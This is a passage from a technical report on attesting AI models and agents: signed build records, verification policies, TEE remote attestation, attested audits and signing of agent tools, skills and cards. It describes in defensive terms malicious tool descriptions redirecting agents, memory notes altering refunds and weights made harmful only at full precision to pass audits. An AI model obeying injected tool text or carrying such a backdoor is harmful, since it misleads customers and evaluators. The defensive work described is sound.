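Besides naming the steps and who may perform them, in-toto's signed plan, called a layout, fixes which outputs feed which inputs. in-toto's *Layout Creation Example* builds one for a small program that Alice owns and that Bob and Carl prepare for release:

| Step | Who may do it | What may go in | What may come out |
|---|---|---|---|
| clone | Bob | No rule | foo.py and nothing else |
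| update-version | Bob | Only files that came out of clone | foo.py, possibly changed |
| package | Carl | Only files that came out of update-version | One archive |

As Bob and Carl work, in-toto's tools hash the files before and after each step and sign a record of the hashes with the key of whoever did the step. If an intruder alters foo.py on its way from Bob to Carl, the hash in Carl's record won't match the one in Bob's, and verification fails. The verifier also unpacks the final archive and compares the foo.py inside with Bob's, in case Carl packed a different one.

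Bob could add a back door to foo.py without breaking a rule, because the update-version step lets him change that file. The layout also lists the commands that Alice expects, but running a different command normally produces only a warning. A layout therefore limits who can tamper and at which step, but somebody still has to review Bob's change.

For the refund model, the lab could assign the ticket dataset to its data team and the training to train.example, and require the training to use only files the data team produced. This rule would catch a poisoned copy in a cache, provided train.example hashes the copy it reads.

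Layouts originally worked with in-toto's own step records, not with newer predicates such as SLSA provenance. in-toto's developers have built a prototype that handles the newer predicates, but they warn against using it in production.

### Witness and Chainloop

A policy engine is a program that applies written rules to evidence and returns a decision. A deployment gate uses that decision to block or allow a release. Cosign can act as a simple policy engine by checking an attestation's contents against rules written in the CUE or Rego language, as Sigstore's *In-Toto Attestations* explains.

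Witness, an open-source tool in the in-toto project, runs the build command, records the inputs and outputs, and signs the record. It also checks the record against a policy, a JSON file that lists each step, the attestation types the step needs, the keys that may sign them and any extra rules in Rego. According to Help Net Security's *Witness*, a failed check returns an error code and a reason, so a release script can stop there.

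The owner also signs the policy, and Witness's tutorial does this with the same key that signed the build. That is convenient for a demonstration but defeats the purpose of a policy. Suppose the refund company requires a build record signed with one key and a test record signed with another. A thief who steals only the build key can forge the build record but not the test record. But if that key also signs the policy, he can write a new policy that doesn't require a test record. The company should therefore keep the policy key away from the build machines.

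Chainloop, another open-source tool, divides these jobs between teams. The security team writes a contract listing what the developers' pipeline must supply for each build, such as a bill of materials and a scan report. A pipeline that stops producing the bill of materials fails the contract. Help Net Security's *Chainloop* reports that the tool also evaluates Rego rules and writes the results into the attestation before signing it, so later edits can be detected. The deployment gate still has to read those results and act on them.

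### A policy for one model

On 1 December 2026 the refund company adopts these rules for any model it loads:

| Evidence | Accepted issuer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Signed manifest | release@lab.example, through the expected identity provider | It matches every file on disk |
| Provenance | train.example | It lists the expected repository and covers every weights file |
| Scan | scan.example or check.example | No findings, with a flaw database under 30 days old |
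| Evaluation | evals.example | It passes the company's threshold and is about the same manifest digest |

An engineer then tries three models. The first is Refund 1.0, the lab's own release. The second is a volunteer's compressed copy of Refund 1.0, published with the lab's original records. The third is Refund 1.1, which came out the day before.

| Evidence | Refund 1.0 | Compressed copy | Refund 1.1 |
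|---|---|---|---|
| Signed manifest | Pass | Fail: the volunteer signed it | Pass |
| Provenance | Pass | Fail: the record is about other files | Pass |
| Scan | Pass, 7 days old | Pass, 3 days old | Pass, 1 day old |
| Evaluation | Pass | Fail: the digest is the original's | Fail: no record exists |
| Decision | Accept | Reject | Reject |

The compressed copy has four genuine attestations, and a tool that checked only for valid signatures would have accepted it. Refund 1.1 fails only because evidence is missing. Nobody has found anything wrong with it, and it may even fix a flaw in 1.0. The company can wait for the evaluators, run their tests itself, or let a named manager sign an exception for that one digest. The exception needs an end date, because open-ended exceptions would soon make the rule meaningless.

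The requirement to cover every weights file is easy to overlook. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) points out that in-toto's Statement format doesn't oblige a verifier to evaluate every subject. A program that stopped at the first match could accept a release in which weights-1 came from the recorded training run but weights-2 did not. As the paper's title suggests, verifiers themselves need hostile tests, so the company should try its policy on models that each break exactly one rule.

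Accepting a clean report from either scanner also lets more malicious models through than requiring clean reports from both. Suppose each scanner misses 40% of malicious models and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, and that their errors are independent. If the company requires both reports to be clean, 16% of malicious models pass and 19% of good ones fail. If one clean report is enough, 64% of malicious models pass and 1% of good ones fail, and a supplier can show the clean report and withhold the other.

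### When evidence is missing

An attacker who can't forge an attestation may be able to delete it. If the company's software rejects bad signatures but accepts unsigned files, the attacker can replace the model, remove its attestations and pass the check. Agent cards, files in which agents describe themselves to other agents, have the same weakness where clients accept unsigned ones. SLSA's solution is to reject any package without provenance. A policy also shouldn't depend on the absence of a bad report, because an attacker can delete the report.

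Many legitimate packages have no attestations. Some are older than the system, and some projects stop producing them for ordinary reasons. Nesbitt notes that npm began accepting trusted publishing from the build service CircleCI in April 2026 but still limits provenance to releases from GitHub and GitLab. A project that moved to CircleCI would therefore stop producing provenance even though nobody had attacked it. PyPI also allows publishers to add attestations after uploading a file, so a missing attestation may appear later.

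A project's own history is a better guide than a rule for all packages. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) explains that PyPI's standard publishing tool creates attestations by default for projects that use trusted publishing, so a project that suddenly stops deserves a second look. In November 2026 PyPI added a security tab that looks for such changes. According to Help Net Security's *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab*, it warns users in these cases:

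- a project that used to provide attestations has stopped
- only some of a release's files have them
- files in one release come from different repositories or build systems
- a release comes from a different repository or workflow than an earlier version

PyPI's design contributor Nicole Harris stresses that a release without attestations isn't necessarily malicious. A new workflow may only mean that an organisation changed its name.

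These warnings help people who read the page, but many installations now happen without anyone looking. Bloom Security estimates that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical machine and close to 350 on a developer's, usually without review, according to Help Net Security. Software needs to make the comparison in those cases.

Python's pylock.toml file, which records the exact packages a project uses, can also store the expected publisher of each package file, including the repository and workflow. *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* suggests comparing these details with the registry's and watching for attestation data that disappears when someone updates pylock.toml. But users have to write the comparison code themselves.

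PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. Before this change, someone with a stolen publishing token could have added a malicious file to an old, trusted release. PyPI knows of no case in which anyone did this.

### What package clients check by default

Few developers write policies, so their protection depends mostly on what the package client does by default. Nesbitt's October 2026 survey finds that these defaults differ sharply between operating systems and programming languages. When Debian's apt or Fedora's dnf accepts a package, the distribution's signature shows that the distribution built it. In Ruby, `gem install` checks the older certificate-based signatures only if the user adds `-P`, and publishers rarely use those signatures.

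*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) compares other clients. NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET, can add its own signature to a package, but the client doesn't require that signature by default. Go's client checks each download against a public log of checksums, so an attacker can't silently replace a version already in the log. But the log also contains versions that attackers published themselves, so a match shows only that the download is identical to the version recorded.

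### One verdict for many users

If the refund company runs 300 servers, it may not want each one to fetch and evaluate four attestations. Its security team can do the work once and sign a Verification Summary Attestation (VSA), which records who checked an artifact, against which policy, and the result. Each server then needs to trust only the security team. A VSA also lets a supplier keep its build process confidential while showing that somebody has checked it.

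The servers still have to check that the VSA is for the model they requested. SLSA describes an attacker who uploads evil-package, obtains a genuine VSA for it, and puts both files where my-package used to be. The signature is valid and the digest matches. The switch is visible only in the `resourceUri` field, which holds the address of the package the verifier examined.

A VSA omits most of the reasons for the verdict. The list of attestations used and the time of the check are both optional. A VSA can record how many of the artifact's dependencies reached each SLSA level, but not which ones, so it won't help a company find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects it. Oracle's *How to use Verification Summary Attestations* includes a real example for a Java library. The result is "PASSED", but the list of verified SLSA levels is empty, and the attached policy requires only one check on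 the library's provenance.

Servers that rely on a VSA can also end up accepting evidence older than the policy allows. Suppose the security team approves a model when its scan data is 29 days old, and the servers accept any VSA for 14 days. A server could load the model when the data is 43 days old, although the policy requires data less than 30 days old. The team should set the VSA to expire no later than the oldest evidence behind it.

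SLSA warns that a VSA gives no protection if someone compromises the verifier. An intruder with the security team's key could approve any model for all 300 servers.

### Withdrawing a statement

A signature remains mathematically valid even after the signed claim becomes false or the issuer no longer stands by it, so verifiers need another way to learn of the change.

**Stolen keys.** If someone steals a lab's long-lived key, the company can remove that key from its policy, but it will then also reject every genuine release the lab signed with it. McCann proposes that registries publish a history of their keys and the dates when each was in use. This works for routine replacement, but a thief could backdate a forgery, and McCann's threat model excludes stolen keys. A separate timestamping service prevents this backdating. With Sigstore's keyless signing, the company can reject whatever the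 lab's account signed during the break-in and keep the earlier releases, if the lab can tell when the break-in began.

According to an advisory on Ecosyste.ms, in-toto verifies signatures without checking whether a PGP key, a common kind of long-lived signing key, has been revoked. The project's owner has to revoke the layout that lists the key. A verifier with an old copy of the layout could go on accepting work signed with a stolen key until the layout expires, which takes four months in in-toto's example.

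Nesbitt (2026), in *signing is for the bad days*, argues that we should plan as if some part of the system is already compromised. If a single signing key sits on a build server, anyone who breaks in can sign anything, and every client will trust it. The update framework TUF divides signing among several roles and can require several keys for one decision, so a stolen key does less damage and the remaining keyholders can replace it.

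**New vulnerabilities.** A newly discovered flaw can make an old clean scan misleading. *VeriSBOM* (2026) proposes a system in which suppliers prove that their dependencies comply with a shared, current policy. In a simulated case, an auditor flagged one dependency as vulnerable, which immediately invalidated the supplier's old proof. The supplier had to remove the dependency and produce a new proof. With ordinary attestations, the company has to repeat the scan or keep its own list of blocked digests. It also has to apply the list to models that are already running, since a gate that checks a model only when it loads won't catch one whose digest is blocked later.

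**Retracted evaluations.** Suppose evals.example discovers that a scoring error made refund 1.0 look safer than it was. It could publish a signed list of withdrawn evaluations, but an attacker might block the company's access to the list. If the company's software treats a missing list as an empty one, refund 1.0 still passes. The list therefore needs an expiry date, and the software has to reject models when it can't get a current copy. An outage at evals.example could then stop the company from deploying anything.

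**Old versions.** A rollback attack, in which an attacker supplies an outdated version, would get past all four of the company's rules. Suppose the lab replaced refund 0.9 because customers could talk it into paying a refund twice. Version 0.9 still has a genuine signature and provenance, and the evaluators passed it before anyone knew about the flaw. The attacker can also get a fresh, clean scan, because scanners don't check for that kind of flaw.

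The company needs a fifth rule that sets a minimum version. TUF similarly uses signed lists of current files, each with a version number and an expiry date. A client refuses a list that has expired or is older than the one it already has. If refund 1.0 fails badly and the company wants to go back to 0.9 for a day, someone has to authorise that explicitly.

Transparency logs are little help here. Someone who deletes an attestation or offers an old release signs nothing new, so no log entry appears. If someone signs a file with stolen signing credentials, servers may accept it before the lab notices the log entry. The entry also stays in the log, so the forged file keeps passing the log check until the company changes its policy.

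## What a running machine can prove about its software

The refund company's policy applies to files the company can hash. If the company rents a server from host.example instead, the server's operator can hand over genuine attestations for Refund 1.0 and then run another model. Remote attestation addresses this by having the server's processor sign a report on the software the machine has loaded.

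### A report signed by the processor

The software runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which on current server processors is usually a whole virtual machine with encrypted memory. The company checks the server before sending any customer data:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes what it loads, such as the firmware and the core of the operating system. Engineers call the resulting digest a measurement.
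2. The company sends a challenge, a random number it has never used before.
3. Software inside the TEE makes a key pair for the connection and asks the processor for a report. The processor signs the measurement, the version of its own firmware, and a digest that covers the challenge and the new public key.
4. The company checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates. The signing key comes from secrets that the maker built into the chip, and nobody should be able to extract it. The company also checks that the maker hasn't revoked that firmware version.
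5. The company compares the measurement with the value it expects, and the challenge with the one it sent.
6. The company encrypts the tickets so that only the holder of the matching private key, inside the TEE, can read them.

Without the challenge, the operator could replay an old report. The connection key is also needed because the operator could otherwise pass the challenge to a machine running the expected software, forward that machine's report, and read the tickets on a different machine.

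The first measurement covers only what the machine loads at start-up. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, describes how Linux can also log the digest of each file it opens later. The machine folds each digest into a register that software can add to but not rewrite:

new value = H(old value ∥ file's digest)

Here H is the hash function and ∥ joins two strings. The company repeats the calculation from the log and compares the result with the signed register value. If the operator deletes an entry or changes the order, the values differ. Once the log passes this check, the company can search it for, say, a library version with a known flaw.

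### Where the expected measurement comes from

The check in step 5 is only as good as the expected value. If host.example just announces that the right measurement is 8d41e7..., the company learns that "something with this digest" is running, as Imamura puts it, but not what the software is.

A build attestation can supply the missing link. The build platform compiles the server's software, works out which measurement a processor will report for it, and signs a Statement containing both (values invented):

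```
{
  "_type": "https://in-toto.io/Statement/v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "refund-server-image", "digest": { "sha256": "f20a9c..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "https://build.example/measurement/v1",
  "predicate": { "launchMeasurement": "8d41e7..." }
}
```

The build platform's signature connects the measurement to a particular image, and provenance connects that image to its source code. The company also needs the processor's signature, which shows that software with the same measurement is running on this machine. Designers of Confidential Containers, a project for running containers in TEEs, planned for this early, and a 2022 talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference described a service for expected values that supports in-toto and SLSA.

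Tinfoil, a company that serves open models from TEEs, uses the method in production. A GitHub workflow builds each release, calculates the expected measurements and publishes them in a Sigstore bundle. Tinfoil's client software checks the bundle and the hardware report, compares the measurements, and sends nothing if they differ. Tinfoil also demonstrates how to check the bundle manually for Amazon's servers. Cosign checks that the project's release workflow signed the record, and a second command decodes the DSSE payload to show the measurements.

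Model weights need an extra step, because the machine loads them after the processor has taken its measurement. Tinfoil connects them through a chain of digests:

- The hardware report covers the command line that starts the operating system.
- The command line contains the digest of a configuration file.
- The configuration file contains the root digest of a Merkle tree over the weights.
- Linux checks every block of the weights against that tree as it reads the block from disk.

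Changing one weight on disk therefore causes a read to fail, and changing the root digest to match would change the measurement. The start-up software also checks a separate signed report from each GPU and stops if any GPU isn't in its protected mode.

The log entry proves which program GitHub built, but not that the program matches the published source, so Tinfoil also makes its builds reproducible. A customer also has to specify which release to accept. If the customer names only the repository, the beta version of the client's checks accepts any release whose freshness record is recent enough, by default at most seven days old, and that may not be the newest release. The refund company would do better to specify the digest of the release it has examined. It should also name its model in each request, because Tinfoil's "auto" setting lets the routing software choose one.

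### Running an evaluation inside a TEE

The same hardware can protect an evaluation. A developer may not want to give an evaluator its weights, and the evaluator may not want to show the developer its test questions, since the developer could train on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both parties send these files to a TEE, which runs the tests and signs the results. Before sending its files, each party checks the TEE's hardware report and encrypts them to the key in that report.

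The design has three protocols, and each ends with a hardware report that also contains the measurement of the TEE's own software:

| Protocol | What enters the TEE | What the report ties together |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare (optional) | The full model | The digests of the full model and of the quantized copy made from it |
| Audit | The model to test, the test code and the test data | The digests of the model and the tests, and the score |
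| Inference | The model and a user's prompt | The model's digest, the prompt, the reply and the score |

In the audit, the TEE runs the tests in a sandbox so that hostile code in the model or the tests can't interfere with the measurements. The report goes into a transparency log. During inference, a new TEE fetches the logged reports, hashes the model the provider loads, and shuts down if the digest doesn't match. The user gets a signed record with each reply and could later use it to show a regulator that a model with a good score gave a harmful answer.

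The paper's text is safer to implement than its pseudocode. The text makes the score part of the signed record, but the pseudocode signs only the digests of the model and the tests, then publishes the score separately. If a system copied the pseudocode literally, someone could attach a better score to a genuine report.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's isolated virtual machines, which have no GPU. They used Llama-3.1-8B, quantized to 4 bits to save memory, and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries) and ToxicChat (real users' messages to a chatbot, a few of which try to get around its safeguards). They then repeated the tests on three set-ups without a TEE:

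| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE, 4 processor cores, 4-bit model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No TEE, 4 cores, 4-bit model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No TEE, 8 cores, 4-bit model | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| No TEE, one L40S GPU, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the TEE and 8 minutes on the GPU. Each token costs about 48 times as much in the TEE. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 is lower because it compares the GPU ($0.12) with an ordinary CPU ($2.61) instead of the TEE. Most of the gap comes from the lack of a GPU. The TEE itself slowed generation by only about 10%, but it needed a machine that cost twice as much per hour because half its cores were reserved for the host.

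### A score for a different model

The prototype tested a 4-bit model because running the full model in that TEE was impractical. The prepare protocol, which is meant to make up for this, proves that the 4-bit model came from the full one. The paper argues that the developer can then deploy the full model, with the audit of the 4-bit model serving as "a valid approximation".

This is the weakest step in the design, because a record of how someone derived one model from another doesn't show that the two behave alike. In the table, the 16-bit model scored 7.5 points higher on MMLU, but it also ran with different software and a different context size, so quantization may not explain the whole difference. Schnabl and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison outside the TEE, but only among quantized models. The 4-bit version answered 56.2% of MMLU questions correctly and the 8-bit version 57.5%, counting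 only valid responses. Out of 500 prompts, the 4-bit version gave toxic replies to 12 and the 8-bit version to 11. These results are reassuring about the average behavior of one honestly produced model, but they can't rule out a rare difference, and they don't include the full-precision model.

A dishonest developer might also try to make the full model behave differently from its quantized version, by reversing the known attack in which weights turn harmful only when someone quantizes them. If that worked, the quantized model would pass the audit and the harmful full model would go into service with the quantized model's score, even though every digest and signature was correct.

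The remedy is to serve exactly the model that the evaluators tested. The inference protocol permits this, but customers then get the quantized model. The alternative is to test the full model, which requires TEEs that include GPUs.

### Testing secret code as well as secret weights

Imamura extends the approach to software whose source is secret. One TEE compiles the source and reports the source's digest with the expected measurement of the finished program. Another TEE examines the same source with agreed tools and reports the source's digest with the findings. A customer checks that the two digests match and that the expected measurement matches that of the machine in use. This shows the customer that the running program came from code that passed those checks, without revealing the code. The software in both TEEs has to be open to inspection, because otherwise the customer would be trusting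 another secret program.

Secret weights behind an open-source server are simpler to handle, because there is nothing to compile. The testing TEE reports a score for a weights digest. The server hashes the weights it loads and includes that digest in its own hardware report. This would suit the refund company if the lab stopped publishing its weights. So far, the prototype only runs a security checker on Python scripts in an Intel TEE and hasn't tested a model on a GPU.

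A developer can still choose which results to show, so Imamura advises customers to specify in advance which tests they require and with which settings. The refund company's policy should do the same for any evaluation the developer can run on demand.

### What current hardware can handle

When Schnabl and colleagues wrote their paper, protected GPUs existed but could not work together, which limited the size of the model. They guessed that a version with GPUs would have perhaps a fivefold overhead. Newer hardware has done much better. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips can encrypt the links between GPUs, so one TEE can span all eight GPUs in a server.

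*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same server with protection on and off. The server had an Intel processor and eight B200 GPUs with about 183 gigabytes of usable memory each. Protection reduced output by about 1.5% when a 229-billion-parameter model ran on four GPUs, and by about 3% on eight. The reduction was larger for very short replies, up to 14% in one test. Training throughput fell by 10% to 13%, because the GPUs exchange more encrypted data.

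Standard serving software produced 34% to 39% less output on a single GPU in protected mode. The software normally copies each new token back from the GPU while the GPU works on the next one, but in protected mode the GPU has to wait for the copy to finish. NVIDIA's software patches remove nearly all of this slowdown.

Each command to the GPU also takes about 12 microseconds longer in protected mode. In a separate test with a 9-billion-parameter model, the software sent about 185 commands for every step of text generation, which adds

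185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

to a step that normally took 4.5. Sending the commands as one batch removes nearly all of this delay.

Employees of Confidential.ai, a vendor, ran the test, but independent measurements on the older H100 also found a fairly small performance loss. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a loss of 4% to 8%, which shrank with larger batches and inputs. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) cautions that moving data between the processor and the GPU causes a larger relative slowdown on Blackwell than on the previous generation, so operators can't assume that H100 settings will work as well on Blackwell.

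Eight B200s have enough memory for a model of several hundred billion parameters at 16 bits, so evaluators no longer need to substitute a quantized version for models of that size. Models that need several servers remain harder, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure them. They also assumed the hardware was secure and left out the time for start-up and remote attestation.

### Who offers it

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed documentation from May 2026 and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock did not offer remote attestation through their model APIs. Google and Amazon already rent out TEEs, and NVIDIA's protected GPUs were on sale, so Ansari concludes that product decisions are holding the providers back. A refund company that wants attested inference can use an open model through a smaller provider such as Tinfoil, or rent a protected server and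 set it up itself.

Apple has deployed the idea at the largest scale. Its Private Cloud Compute (PCC), launched in 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Before a device sends data, the server presents a hardware report whose measurements must match an entry in a public transparency log, as Converge Digest explains. Apple publishes the software for outside researchers to inspect. To read one journalist's requests with a special version of the software, Apple would have to put that version in the public log, or the journalist's device would not connect.

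PCC originally ran only on Apple's own chips in Apple's own data centres. In June 2026 Apple announced an extension to Google Cloud, using Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chips. InfoQ notes that Apple's most sensitive cloud AI work would run on machines that Apple neither owns nor operates. Apple still decides which software its devices will accept. According to its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple also keeps an append-only record of every Google machine in the fleet. For components that could leak user data, it requires evidence that rests on at least two independent vendors, so a flaw in one company's chip shouldn't be enough to fool a device.

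Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) reports that the protections on Google Cloud would arrive gradually during a summer preview, and that Apple promised to publish all the software for inspection. According to Google Cloud, Google and Apple also built an open-source version of the software that runs beneath the protected machines. Apple designed all this for privacy. A phone can confirm that a server runs software Apple has published, but this check doesn't show how well the model on the server performed in safety tests.

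### Trusting the chip and the building

Remote attestation moves trust from the operator to the chip maker. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version, lists what a user still has to trust: AMD, the firmware on its security processor, and the cryptography. The user must also trust whoever has physical access to the machine, which in most clouds is the same company whose software the TEE is meant to guard against.

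Recent research has cast doubt on that last assumption. In 2025 two groups published practical attacks on TEEs that require attaching equipment to a server. Imamura notes that one of them, TEE.fail, can extract the keys that sign hardware reports, using equipment that costs less than $1,000. Anyone with such a key can sign a report for software that isn't running, and the report will pass all of a customer's checks. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to the way current processors encrypt memory, which the makers can fix only in new hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from an older generation of AMD server chips without physical access.

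These attacks matter most when the machine's owner has a reason to cheat. A model provider that wants to save money by substituting a cheaper model can take its time attacking servers in its own building, but would have a much harder time in the guarded data centre of a separate cloud company. The refund company should therefore ask where the server is, who can open it, and which chip it has. For the same reason, Imamura recommends that a neutral party host the machines that run audits.

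Running an audit on TEEs from several makers is another defence, because a forger would have to break all of them. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that each additional TEE holds a copy of the weights and the test questions, so breaking just one could leak them.

When a chip maker fixes a flaw by updating firmware, it can revoke the old version, and reports signed under that version then fail verification. An evaluator has to rerun the tests on updated machines to get a valid report. Rebuilding software can be more disruptive, because if the build isn't reproducible, the new copy has a different measurement and the operator also has to replace the running program.

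### Changes after the measurement

A hardware report describes what the machine loaded at start-up. An attacker who later exploits a flaw in the software could change what the program does in memory without changing the measurement. Restarting the machine often and mounting its disks read-only, as Tinfoil does, limits how long such a change can last.

Ordinary data can change the system's behaviour without an attack. Suppose the refund assistant reads its instructions from a database, and an employee raises the automatic refund limit from $50 to $5,000. The measurement stays the same because the database isn't part of the measured software. Tinfoil similarly leaves customers' optional storage volumes out of the measurement, and an operator could restore an older copy of one. The company could require the assistant to load only instructions with an approved digest, but then each edit would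 need a new approval.

The problem is greater for agents, which constantly take in new text. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) observes that an agent with valid credentials can act outside its mandate immediately after the check, for example because a malicious message has changed its goals. More frequent hardware reports wouldn't help, since the message arrives as ordinary input.

### Proofs without special hardware

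A zero-knowledge proof of inference would remove the need to trust a chip maker. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, similar to a digest, and computes a proof for each reply that those weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, and a key stolen from a processor wouldn't help anyone forge one.

These proofs still take far too much computation for large models. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading systems add an overhead of thousands of times the ordinary computation, and take up to 15 minutes for a single token from a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 200-token reply to a refund request would take 50 hours. A TEE adds an overhead of a few percent. None of the four providers in Ansari's review offered such proofs.

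Jin and colleagues propose a cheaper compromise called AFTUNE, in which the provider runs the model on ordinary GPUs and records digests of the intermediate results between groups of layers. Later, the customer picks some groups at random, and a TEE recomputes them and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences. The TEE never has to hold the whole model, so an ordinary processor is enough. As with spot checks of a training run, this would probably expose a provider that had substituted a different model, but it could miss tampering with a single group. The refund company would also learn of a problem only afterwards, when the assistant might already have paid the refunds.

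## What there is to attest in an agent

The refund company can identify its model by a digest and, if it rents a server with the right hardware, check which software the server loaded. But the model is only one of nine parts that determine what the assistant does.

| Part | Stable digest? | Who controls it | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Yes for downloaded weights, no for a hosted model | The lab or the hosting provider | Every few months, perhaps without notice if hosted |
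| Runtime code | Yes | Its developers, though the company picks the version | With each update |
| System prompt | Yes for the template, no once the runtime adds a date or a name | The company | Whenever an employee edits it |
| Tool definitions | Yes for a saved copy | Whoever runs the tool server | At any time |
| MCP servers | Yes if run locally, no if remote | The company or an outside operator | At any time if remote |
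| Skills | Yes, for the whole directory | Their authors, though the company installs them | With each installation or update |
| Permissions | Only for the part kept in a settings file | The company and the services that issue access tokens | When somebody grants or withdraws access |
| Memory | Only for a snapshot | The agent, and anyone whose words it stores | In every conversation |
| Sampling settings, such as how much randomness goes into each word | Yes | The company, within limits the provider sets | Rarely |

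Otsuka and colleagues treat the weights as stable until somebody retrains the model, but the prompt, tools and credentials as changeable. They place most identity-related weaknesses among the changeable parts, because an attacker can inject text into a prompt or steal a credential without touching the model. Permissions are especially hard to determine. The paper cites a finding that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, so several other programs may share an agent's permissions.

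### One digest for the fixed parts

The company can combine the fixed parts into a configuration digest. It hashes each part, writes the results in a list with a fixed order, and hashes the list. For the refund assistant, the list might look like this (values invented):

```
model              sha256:4be1d7...
runtime            sha256:a41f7c...
system-prompt      sha256:0c93aa...
tool-definitions   sha256:77f0e2...
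ticket-server      sha256:63d9b1...
payment-server     https://pay.example/mcp
skills             sha256:d18b45...
permissions        sha256:2ea6c9...
sampling           sha256:95b3f8...
```

The company can hash the ticket server's program because it runs that server, but it can only record the address of the payment server, which another firm runs. The list leaves out memory. Hashing the whole list gives the configuration digest, c37e10....

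Now suppose that four things change in one week:

| Change | Entry affected | New configuration digest? |
|---|---|---|
| pay.example rewrites the description of its refund tool | tool-definitions | Yes |
| An employee installs a skill for translating tickets | skills | Yes |
| The assistant stores a note that a certain customer never needs a receipt | None | No |
| pay.example changes its code but not its tool descriptions | None | No |

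To catch a changed tool description, the runtime has to hash the definitions it receives in each session. If it hashes a copy that the company saved at approval, the digest will stay the same even if the server later sends different text. Descriptions matter because the model reads them as part of its instructions. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration in which a malicious tool description changed how an agent used a trusted tool on another server.

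The digest also changes when someone corrects a typo in the prompt, so the company should keep the list too, to show which part changed.

Adding memory to the list would change the digest after every conversation, so it would soon stop matching any approved value. The company could instead clear the memory between customers or start each session from an approved snapshot. It could also save a copy of the memory at the start of each session and sign the copy's digest. The signed copy wouldn't stop the bad note from influencing a refund, but it would let an investigator check later what was in the assistant's memory when that session began.

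### Tools behind an address

Suppose pay.example starts keeping a copy of every customer record the assistant sends. The address and tool definitions stay the same, so the configuration digest does too.

Metere (2026) explains in *Attested Tool-Server Admission* that MCP standardises messages but not trust. The runtime reads the server's own list of its tools and starts calling them, with no rule about which servers it may use or how sensitive the data may be. Metere encountered this problem when connecting an agent to Gmail, Calendar and Drive through Google-operated servers. Microsoft adds that anyone can host a server and that MCP has no built-in policy check before a call.

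A tool definition also leaves out what the server can do on its own machine. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, points out that a server offering to search files may also run arbitrary commands. MCPShield stores digests of server configurations to detect edits, but this protects only the customer's side of the connection.

Since July 2026, MCP has allowed any request to go to any copy of a server. The change makes large services easier to run, but two calls in the same conversation can now reach machines running different versions of the software.

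If the company ran the payment server itself, it could check the program's digest and provenance, though the malicious dforge-mcp release also had valid provenance. For a remote server, the company could ask pay.example to run the software in a TEE and publish the expected measurement, but few operators are likely to do this for one customer. The company would do better to limit the damage by capping refunds at the payment account, sending only the fields each call needs, and comparing the day's refunds with its bank records.

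### Signed skills

Skills are easier to attest because the company downloads the files. NVIDIA signs its own skills with OMS, the format for signing models. According to NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, the signature covers the whole directory because instructions, scripts and reference files all need review. Customers check the signature file, skill.oms.sig, against NVIDIA's root certificate.

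In May 2026, NVIDIA still called this a public experiment. By August, it was scanning and signing every skill it listed as verified, and publishing a description, called a skill card, with each one. Its release process also includes tests of whether the skill improves an agent's work. NVIDIA keeps these steps separate, so the signature shows only that the skill NVIDIA shipped is the one it reviewed.

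ClawHub has moved more slowly. In February, according to Bhardwaj, publishers needed no review, signature or declaration of what a skill could do. By about June, OpenClaw was publishing a skill card alongside the scan verdict for each new skill. ClawHub checks the card's contents instead of copying the publisher's description. Users can display the card with the "verify" command, but OpenClaw doesn't mention a signature when describing the command. An intruder who controlled ClawHub could therefore change a skill and its card together.

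Signing was only a proposal at ClawHub in mid-2026, and the registry appears not to have introduced it since. Users can install add-ons such as *Skillsign*, a single Python file listed on ClawHub that signs and checks skill folders. ClawHub's scan marked it suspicious in May. This may be a false alarm, since a signing tool has to handle private keys, but users would still be relying on a flagged skill to check their other skills.

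### Signed agent cards

When agents work together, an attacker who replaces one agent's card can redirect requests or add harmful tool definitions. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes a two-layer defence in Rossoctl, an open-source program that manages agents on server clusters.

At build time, a GitHub workflow signs the card through Sigstore and attaches provenance that lists the repository and commit. At runtime, a system called SPIRE gives each running program a short-lived identity, which Rossoctl uses to confirm that the card matches the program serving it. The build signature is meant to catch a card that was altered before a legitimate program serves it, and the runtime check is meant to catch an impostor presenting a genuine signed card.

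Administrators can start in an audit mode that only reports failures. Once they turn on enforcement, a card with an invalid signature never becomes active, but a card with no signature still does. Red Hat allows this so that teams can adopt signing gradually. However, it lets an intruder get past the build-time check by deleting the signature. Requiring a signature from every agent that has had one before would close most of this gap without blocking older cards.

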